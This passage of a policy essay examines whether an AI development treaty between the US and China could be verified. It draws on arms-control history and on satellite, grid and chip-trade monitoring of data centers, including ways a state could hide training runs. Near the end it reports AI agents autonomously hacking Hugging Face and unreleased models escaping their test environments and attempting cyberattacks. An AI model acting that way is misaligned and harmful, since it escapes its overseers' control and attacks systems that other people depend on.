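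The parties have tried to add verification several times. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but many states have not taken part regularly. Experts examined 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated a draft protocol that included mandatory declarations and visits to facilities. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose government and commercial secrets. In 2022 the parties set up a working group that took up verification again, but the convention still has no standing verification regime.

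Signing the ban on biological weapons early may have made it harder to add inspections later, because states that wanted a ban already had one and could no longer refuse to sign until the others accepted inspections. Negotiators separated chemical weapons from biological ones around 1970, partly because they thought a chemical ban would need stronger verification. The resulting convention of 1993 has declarations, industry inspections and a permanent inspectorate, even though chemical plants also have peaceful uses. But states had no ban on possessing chemical weapons for about two decades after they agreed to ban biological ones. Chemicals are also easier to check than microbes, since a militarily useful stockpile takes large quantities and inspectors can track the main ingredients.

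### When did early signing help?

| | Strategic arms | Nuclear tests | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could see | Launchers, but not the warheads inside | Atmospheric tests and larger underground ones | Very little |
| Could they distinguish banned from permitted activity? | Usually, with counting rules | Yes for atmospheric tests; the 150-kiloton cap needed calibration | Rarely, because the ban depends on purpose |
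| Forum for working on verification | Standing commission from 1972 | Group of Scientific Experts from 1976 | No standing technical body |
| Time taken | 15 years from SALT I to the INF Treaty; 22 to START's entry into force | 16 years from the threshold treaty's signing to its entry into force; 33 from the 1963 treaty to the CTBT | No regime after 54 years |

Early signing worked best when states limited something they could already monitor and left the rest for later. The 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile limits had immediate effects, and their success did not depend on later improvements in verification. But they also left large gaps, which allowed both sides to continue testing underground and add MIRVs. The biological weapons convention covered far more from the start, but its parties could not monitor what they had banned.

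A technical body seems to help verification catch up, but three cases are too few to show how much. The biological convention had neither a technical body nor observable objects, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Seismologists might have solved the yield problem without the Geneva group, and a permanent commission could not have made weapons laboratories distinguishable from vaccine laboratories.

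Exposure of a serious failure can also prompt reform. Baker describes how governments greatly strengthened the nuclear inspection system after Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite international inspections. Yeltsin's admission did not lead to similar reform for biological weapons. Nuclear inspectors already had an agency and rights of access that governments could extend, whereas the biological convention had neither.

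An AI agreement could resemble any of these cases, depending on what it limited. A cap on very large data centers would be closest to the launcher limits, because other states can probably see the buildings. A ban on certain kinds of algorithm research would be more like the biological convention. The long delays in the nuclear cases are a warning for a field that changes within months, but the delay in getting inspectors into missile bases was mostly political. Once Gorbachev's government accepted inspection, the first American inspections of Soviet missile bases came less than two years after the Stockholm agreement.

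## What can national intelligence already see of AI development?

Governments can see the largest AI data centers from orbit, whether or not the host country cooperates. How far a treaty could rely on this depends on the smallest site they can find and how much training a developer could do at a site just below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, give probably the most detailed public estimates. If nobody is hiding anything, they think sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. If a state is hiding sites, they cannot rule out an undetected site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

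### Satellite imagery

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find data centers by looking for cooling units alongside rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. The analysts then count and measure the cooling fans, estimate how much power the site can use, and work out how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The error can be larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

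The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, draws 170 MW and uses two specific models of Huawei chip. Epoch made these estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and chip data, without access to the site.

Satellite imagery is better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. In this case and a second one, in Memphis, the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation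 warns that even very large data centers may look too generic for analysts to find from scratch.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs disappear as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling equipment, often towers, which only 3% of small and medium-sized US commercial buildings have. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

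The 10 MW figure comes from a single experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published software that classifies sites as data centers or other buildings. It found all 30 data centers above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be well below 10. The software may also miss some sites above 10 MW, since a classifier that misses one in ten would still find all 30 about 4% of the time.

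Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. Commercial satellite images now have pixels of 30 centimeters or less, so outside researchers already have images roughly as sharp as the best that American negotiators had for SALT I. Government satellites are presumably better, and governments can afford to search whole countries repeatedly.

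Some evidence also suggests that the limit is too optimistic. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips get hotter. Infrared cameras might help in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart point out that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. They think governments could use infrared monitoring within a year. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 meters, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves testing such images on data centers to future research.

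Koopmanschap and Barten also cite Epoch AI's 2025 finding that identified facilities held 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A small research group roughly tripled its coverage in about a year, which suggests that the original 15% reflected limited effort more than concealment. Much of the remaining capacity may also be unhidden but outside Epoch AI's focus, which is large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

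### Electricity use

A large AI cluster uses a lot of power day and night, so it stands out in electricity records, but those records are hard to get. Koopmanschap and Barten say that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that a foreign government might have to obtain grid data through espionage.

Even with the records, Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that a 10 MW load would identify an AI site, since smelters, paper mills and large hospitals can look similar. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 MW.

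Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic. He considers clusters as small as 16 H100s, which need about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. An AI cluster's load stays steady overnight, when most businesses use far less power. Of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly as steady. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

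The two studies disagree partly because they assume different data. Koopmanschap and Barten mostly consider how large a load is, whereas Parshall also uses its pattern over the day. More importantly, Parshall's method needs meters that the investigator trusts, so he limits his conclusion to a government searching its own territory. The method could help a state enforce a treaty at home, but Washington could learn little about China from it unless Beijing shared its grid data. Analysts outside a country can still roughly estimate a site's power supply from its substations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, a new substation was about the same size as one that could supply 150 MW, and the local utility's plans later confirmed that it would supply about as much.

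### Chip sales and ownership

Chips leave a commercial trail even when nobody can see the building they are in. Epoch AI counted about 20 million H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, at the end of 2025. It thinks about 16 million of those were in operation and the rest had been sold too recently to be running. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count as 20.2 million, with 15.7 million traced to an owner, but they treat these figures as numbers of individual chips.

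Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses chipmakers' financial reports, industry analysts and news coverage to estimate who owns AI chips. For a treaty, these estimates have two large gaps. They don't show where the chips are or who uses them, and OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing capacity from other companies. The estimate for China also leaves out smuggled chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is weak because OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest in the world, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Ownership records therefore cannot rule out a secret cluster the size of Abilene, though satellites very probably could.

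Governments have better records than outside researchers. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for a surge in chip imports beyond what a country's declared sites need, and financial data for unusually large purchases. The sums would be hard to miss, since a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million and a 100 MW site about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Baker and colleagues add that data centers need many specialised parts besides AI chips, so records from the suppliers of those parts could also reveal a site.

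Customs data become less useful when a country makes its own chips, as China increasingly does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts an outside estimate and expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible one. China can estimate American compute more easily, because American companies publish financial reports and local governments put many building and air-quality permits online.

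### Intercepted signals and human sources

Signals intelligence may reveal less about training than expected. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the data center, while traffic on the outside network, such as data downloads, is modest and irregular. They do not estimate how small a site this outside traffic could reveal. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be near the site, so they can help confirm suspicions about a known location but can't be used to search a whole country.

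Intercepted messages between officials or engineers could reveal much more, including plans for a site that does not exist yet. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often this would work. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a study according to which no AI data center is safe from Chinese spying. If that is right, the poor security that worries American companies would also make it harder for them to hide a forbidden project from Beijing. But a government that learns of a violation through spying may be reluctant to reveal its evidence, a concern American military chiefs had in 1968.

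Human sources could report what no sensor can detect, such as the purpose of a training run. Wasil and colleagues propose paying whistleblowers and point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million in 2016. It is unclear how well such rewards would work on someone in a closed foreign military program.

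Large sites involve many people who could become informants. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 chips needs about one hands-on repair a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would need 625 repairs a year, or nearly two a day. It would also need builders, electricians and researchers. Smaller sites have fewer potential informants.

Scher and colleagues give a nuclear precedent for combining these sources. Satellite images and documents from member states' intelligence services helped international inspectors investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would each build their own verification effort on their existing intelligence agencies, alongside an international body. The draft treaty borrows the ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's national technical means.

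### How much training could go unseen?

The detection limit only matters for a treaty once it is converted into training runs. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The earlier examples assumed that chips work at this full speed, but training usually achieves less, and Parshall assumes 40%. At that rate, 10,000 H100s do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

| Training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
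|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Every time in the table could be half as long if, as Epoch AI believes, most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Very long runs are not a realistic threat, however, because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake them. Parshall estimates that the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months at today's rate of progress, and about two years under a treaty that slowed progress.

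Intelligence alone cannot verify bans on training at the lowest proposed compute thresholds. A site of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can find, would take three days to exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a month to exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention. A site with 1,000 of these chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

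The bans at 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are more promising. In two years, 10,000 H100s would reach only about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 × 10²⁶ with 8-bit numbers. A secret site capable of breaking the ban would therefore be large enough for satellites to find, unless it was deliberately concealed. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, drawing about 32 MW, could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in two years with 8-bit numbers.

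The ban is less secure against a state that conceals its sites. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 290 days, or in about five months if it used 8-bit numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster that size would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule it out. A state that relied only on intelligence could expect to make cheating risky but could not be sure of catching it.

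Limits on computing speed are easier to compare with what satellites can find, because they translate directly into the size of a site. *Keep the Future Human* would ban speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which is well above the smallest site satellites can normally detect. The ban in *A Narrow Path* starts at 10¹⁹, or 10,000 H100s, which is right at that detection threshold. Both plans also require licenses at speeds that 100 to 1,000 chips could reach, which is too few for intelligence agencies to check reliably.

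The amount of computing that 10 MW can power depends on the chips. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, every 10 MW runs about 4,800 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google site in Nebraska runs about 8,400 on the same power, and projections for 2028 imply about 23,000. A site with 23,000 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 21 months using 8-bit numbers. If satellites still found only sites above 10 MW, even an unconcealed site could then go undetected while breaking the strictest cap that intelligence can support today. Chinese sites use less efficient chips, so for now they are somewhat easier to find than American sites with the same computing capacity.

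### Training, scattered runs and better algorithms

Finding every large data center would not be enough to verify a ban on large training runs. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from others. From above, a data center training a new model also looks the same as one answering users' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that power-meter readings could usually distinguish the two, but someone would have to install the meter at the site.

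This is a serious problem for the 10²⁷ cap. With 8-bit numbers, a million H100-equivalents could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks, so a company with a site like Abilene could break the cap in a data center that is already publicly known. Intelligence can support a limit on the number or size of large data centers, but a limit on what happens inside them also needs inspections or chip mechanisms. Analysts may not even know which company is using a site. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

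Developers may also be able to spread a run over many small sites, none of which is visible from space. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years would take about 130 sites with 16 H100s each. He counts 235,000 sites in the United States that use enough electricity to hide such a cluster. Inspectors visiting these sites at random would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 within two years. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take only 13 sites, they would need about 24,000 visits a year. A government could carry out these inspections at home, but would need a rival's permission to do so in the rival's territory.

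It is uncertain how well scattered training would work at the frontier, because the sites have to exchange updates over slower connections. Ansari warns that if the technique keeps scaling, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade.

Satellites cannot detect better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ in about two years, and a site with 10,000 H100s could then reach it in 290 days. Parshall assumes slower progress under a treaty, with efficiency improving by 50% each year, so the same drop would take almost six years. At either rate, governments would have to lower the cap to keep covering the same capability, and a lower cap is harder for intelligence agencies to check.

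### How data centers compare with missile silos

The largest data centers are conspicuous, fixed and slow to build, like the missile silos that satellites counted under SALT I. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, and much of the construction is visible. The number of sites is also small enough to monitor. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. This was probably an undercount, but it is similar to the 1,618 Soviet ICBM launchers that American analysts had to track.

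Silos had a single purpose, so an analyst who found a new one could count it against the limit, though the United States could not always tell at first whether a new Soviet silo was for missiles or a control center. Most data centers above 10 MW, by contrast, are legal businesses, and many do not train AI at all. Intelligence agencies in 1972 also had sources of evidence besides satellites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists overflight photography and seismographs. Seismographs detected nuclear tests at a distance, but there is no equivalent yet for training runs.

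The closest parallel may be the multiple warheads on a missile, which satellites could not count. Similarly, a data center may look much the same from above after its owner replaces the chips. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have about four and a half times its present computing capacity by 2028, while its power grows by only two thirds. Satellite images might show the added cooling but not most of the increase in computing capacity.

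AI development can give analysts less warning than missile deployment did. New missiles took years to deploy. Analysts could spot a new data center a year or more before any training began there, but a forbidden training run at an existing data center could be over within weeks.

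## Would better technology settle how much verification is enough?

The case for waiting assumes that verification technology will eventually be good enough to remove the objection to signing. The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit, credits sixty years of nuclear limits largely to technology and says that AI urgently needs the same kind of tools. SALT I fits this account. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that improvements in satellites explain why SALT I succeeded after similar American-Soviet talks in 1964 on freezing missile forces had failed.

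The ban on all nuclear tests gives much less support to the idea that better technology would settle how much verification is enough. *The CTBT* (Mackby, 2014) quotes Secretary of State John Kerry calling the treaty's verification regime "one of the great accomplishments of the modern world". Twelve years later, the United States still has not ratified the treaty.

### "Adequate" and "effective"

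During the SALT years, American officials asked for "adequate" verification. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, explained in 1979 that this meant identifying any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond sufficiently. In practice, the standard also depended on the available equipment. A declassified study from the NRO, the satellite agency, describes the verification measures of 1972 and 1974 as those "deemed adequate" largely on the basis of experience in the late 1960s.

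The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* says the new test was more stringent and emphasized on-site inspection. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, explained the test in a speech on December 15, 1987, a week after the INF Treaty was signed. The speech is in a file that includes the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze wanted to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect such violations in time to respond. That is almost the same as Brown's definition of "adequate", so the stricter word mainly changed how much inspection officials expected.

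Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, might rule that out, and he did not want Soviet inspectors to have that access in the United States. He argued that a few hidden missiles would not matter much, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing.

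Even with a shared standard, officials disputed the facts. A newspaper article in the same file describes a Pentagon argument in early 1988 over how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviet government had declared 650. The article's unnamed sources said Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the Soviet force. If they were right, political pressure was affecting the evidence as well as the standard.

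### The same test for AI

To apply Nitze's test to AI, governments would have to decide how large a forbidden training run must be to matter, how soon and with what probability they must detect it, and what they could still do about it by then.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026, with James McKeon) describes the core task of the International Atomic Energy Agency as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, and inspectors aim to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month. AI has no equivalent figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. A treaty could ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but a run 1% over the cap might make no military difference.

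The time available to stop a violation depends on how fast the violator can train. At the speeds used earlier, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 290 days. If other governments need 60 days to confirm the first evidence and 30 days to act on it, they have to notice the run within 200 days. Monitors with a 20% chance of noticing it each month would have a 77% chance of doing so in time. If the chips used 8-bit numbers and finished in 145 days, the same monitors would have only 55 days, and their chance would fall to 34%. A site with a million H100s could finish in about a month, so even if monitors noticed the run immediately, the 90 days needed to confirm and act would be too long.

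Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that detecting a finished model is "information, not a warning." He wants chips that report their activity during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that the parties have agreed on in advance.

Nitze's reassurance about hidden missiles also does not apply well to AI. A developer can test a secret model in private, on the chips that trained it, without troops or special bases. Running many copies takes many chips, but from outside it would look like ordinary data center use.

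Negotiators can reduce the amount of verification they need by choosing a different limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a state can accept weaker monitoring of a limit of 100 nuclear weapons than of a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much less when both sides have a hundred. For the same reason, states might tolerate more cheating under an AI agreement that left both sides with capable models. But a complete halt is the easiest limit to observe, so the limit that needs the least monitoring may not be the easiest to check.

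### What monitoring gives away

Coe and Vaynman do not think fear of cheating alone can explain why arms control is so rare. A state could remove that fear by letting the other side's inspectors look wherever they wanted, but the inspectors may learn things that would help their side in a war. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

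They derive both requirements from a model of bargaining between two states. In the model, λ is the chance that a secret arming effort succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let G be what a successful cheater gains compared with one who is caught, and S the most that the agreement can offer a state for complying. Leaving out the cost of arming and the discounting of future benefits, a state has no reason to cheat when

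(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G,

which means that τ has to be at least

λ / (1 − λ) × (G/S − 1).

In a hypothetical case where G is five times S, the monitors need to catch 21% of unfinished efforts if λ is 5%, 71% if λ is 15%, and all of them if λ is 20%. Faster AI development would raise λ, so monitoring could improve every year and still fall further short of what an agreement needs.

That calculation sets a minimum for τ. The security requirement sets a maximum, and an agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. When monitoring reveals no useful secrets, there is no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman find that the two sides can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat. This result assumes that little arming can happen before the other side can react, which is reasonable for warships but less so for AI.

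The most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The disputed sites were mostly Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that concealed the weapons programs and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons, but Saddam was obstructing inspectors at least partly to protect his own life.

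Inspections can also expose a weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The government feared that France would find out and stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it.

Sometimes a measurement used to check compliance also reveals a secret. Allan Krass gives an example in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Data from missile tests helped American analysts measure how heavy a load a missile could carry, which SALT II limited. The data also helped them estimate the missile's accuracy, which military planners badly wanted to know even though the treaty did not limit it.

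The INF negotiators found a way to reduce this problem. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. It instead proposed monitoring a single Soviet factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors X-rayed any container leaving the factory that was large enough to hold a banned missile, and asks whether something similar could work for computers. Inspectors could use a missile's size as a simple test, but training runs have no obvious equivalent, since a forbidden run may differ from a permitted one only in its length.

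### Telling banned from permitted uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, asked why states can limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They rated 24 military technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, based on the technology's physical features, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly it could be converted. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use the technology. States need more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and that monitoring exposes more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

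| | Niche uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few technical barriers to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or limited access |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, at a tolerable risk | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

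Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They do not claim that technology alone determines whether states agree. A technology can be easy to distinguish in one respect and hard in another.

AI chips clearly belong in the right-hand column, because the same cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists and intelligence agencies. Their row depends on what a treaty limits. A cap on data center size is closer to the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which spies and newspapers could monitor because battleships were hard to hide. A rule about what the chips compute is much closer to the dead zone. Daley places large AI clusters uneasily between missile silos and biotechnology, which seems right for an agreement limiting both size and use.

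### How the standard can keep rising

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) studied how governments and their critics used arguments about verification in nuclear test negotiations. Gallagher concludes that agreements happen when the key players at home and abroad want one and believe that workable verification will not cost too much. Players who do not want significant limits can use the real difficulties of verification to block an agreement.

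Cavity decoupling was a real difficulty. If a state sets off a nuclear explosion in a large enough underground cavity, the shock reaching the walls is too weak to crush the rock, and the tremor is much smaller. A 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome reduced the tremor about seventyfold. At that rate, a 5-kiloton test would produce about the same tremor as an ordinary 70-ton test.

Daley draws on Gallagher's history to explain how each side used this possibility. An evader would need suitable geology and would have to dig the cavity, contain the explosion, and avoid leaving other evidence. Opponents of a complete test ban could assume the evader would manage all of this and argue that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters could stress the difficulty of evasion and the consequences for a state of being caught. Seismology alone did not determine either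 side's standard for adequate verification. The gap between three and seven inspections a year in 1963 also reflected a political judgment about how much doubt to accept.

Training scattered across many small sites could play the same role in a debate over an AI treaty. A senator opposed to the treaty could assume that scattered training works perfectly for frontier models, and engineers could not yet prove otherwise.

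Coe and Vaynman disagree with the emphasis on domestic politics. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because each government refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. If monitoring revealed few secrets, governments could offer more of it and the hawks would have less to object to. The INF Treaty supports this view. But Gallagher's study ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not an American priority, even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Because the administration did not want the ban, better monitoring could not have won its support.

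Officials can also be too lenient. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington usually hesitates to call out violations or act on them, because it wants to protect the arms control process. Nitze's test assumes that a government will use the time it has to respond, so earlier detection does not help much if officials prefer to ignore violations.

A fairer standard would compare monitoring under a treaty with monitoring without one. Graham and Hafemeister (2021) take this approach to the test ban treaty, which the Senate rejected on October 13, 1999. They ask how much the treaty's sensors add to American monitoring, and whether the United States could get on-site inspections without the treaty. Verification was never the only issue in the Senate, and they also ask about the reliability of old warheads.

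### Could a stronger monitor make agreement harder?

Daley's main argument is that in AI these problems make each other worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let monitors watch it. The aim is to give both countries warning, and neither has to stop. He expects a cycle:

1. A government worries about what the monitoring data could reveal, so it restricts the data.
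2. The other government is left with more doubt about compliance.
3. Its domestic critics use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first government worry more.

AI could speed up this cycle because it is good at drawing conclusions from scattered data. Records of when chips are busy might reveal a laboratory's schedule of experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with power use, hiring and satellite images. The government providing the records also has to worry about what future AI systems could extract from them. Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold, which gives critics another reason to call the monitoring inadequate.

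The invented figures below show how a better monitor could make an agreement impossible. One side insists on at least an 80% chance of detecting a violation. The other will accept no more than 20 units of damage from exposed secrets.

| Access | Detection now | Damage now | Detection with better AI analysis | Damage with better AI analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 30% | 2 | 40% | 6 |
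| Chip counts | 60% | 8 | 70% | 22 |
| Chip counts and power records | 80% | 18 | 90% | 40 |
| Full activity logs | 95% | 50 | 98% | 90 |

At present, chip counts and power records satisfy both sides. With better analysis, every level of access detects more cheating, but no level satisfies both sides. This result holds only if damage grows faster than detection. Daley measures neither, so his claim describes a risk rather than an established trend.

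Satellites are a partial counterexample to Daley's cycle. They helped the United States verify limits on Soviet missiles, but Krass notes in the SIPRI chapter that they were also among its most important sources for choosing nuclear targets. The Soviet Union still dropped its objection to satellite photography in 1963, probably because its own satellites were just as useful to it. It also could not have stopped the American ones without attacking them. The cycle is a bigger danger for monitoring that needs permission, such as inspections and reports from chips.

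### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's first remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the monitored country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. In the table, a filter that halved the damage would make chip counts and power records acceptable again, now with 90% detection. Daley proposes that a technical body test how much the system leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data.

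Daley also wants experts to test claims about evasion under conditions both sides agree on in advance, with independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. The most sensitive methods would stay secret. Joint testing could begin unofficially, before governments commit to negotiating positions. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for the test ban, but AI developers cannot wait two decades, so he proposes short rounds of testing and revision. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

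Panda and McKeon, writing from experience with nuclear weapons, likewise urge the field to prepare technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. They propose an exchange among verification experts. They think politics, at home and abroad, was the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification, although the available technology also limited it. They warn against designing verification around the worst case. No monitoring system would pass if every conceivable evasion counted as a fatal flaw. Governments find it hard to avoid worst-case design when the stakes are high, and AI has plenty of possible worst cases, including a rogue superintelligence and a rival that crosses a dangerous threshold first.

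Cryptography may do some of the filtering. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement about a training run is true without revealing the information behind it. A well-designed protocol can firmly limit what the proof reveals, if its assumptions hold. Daley also cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Those tasks are much more limited than a full monitoring system facing a hostile state. Still, the more secrets cryptography protects, the less reason a government has to refuse access.

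Technical evidence also limits what each side can plausibly claim in the political argument. In the dispute over the 150-kiloton cap, direct measurements at the two test sites gave both governments a common basis for judging seismic estimates. Joint tests could do the same for AI by measuring, for example, how often power meters miss a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP when the operator tries to disguise it. If the meters missed one run in ten, critics could no longer claim that they usually fail, and supporters could not call them foolproof. Governments would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

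## Is missing verification what holds Washington and Beijing back?

If states refuse binding limits because they cannot catch cheating, the words and actions of the two leading AI powers should show some sign of it. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limits the development of AI and, as far as has been published, none requires either country to verify anything.

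### What the two governments have agreed

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalize it. In July, 700 OpenAI agents acting autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Salib and Simon Goldstein mention several incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. By mid-September, worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The article also cautions against writing the two leaders off, but so far the warning in its title looks more accurate.

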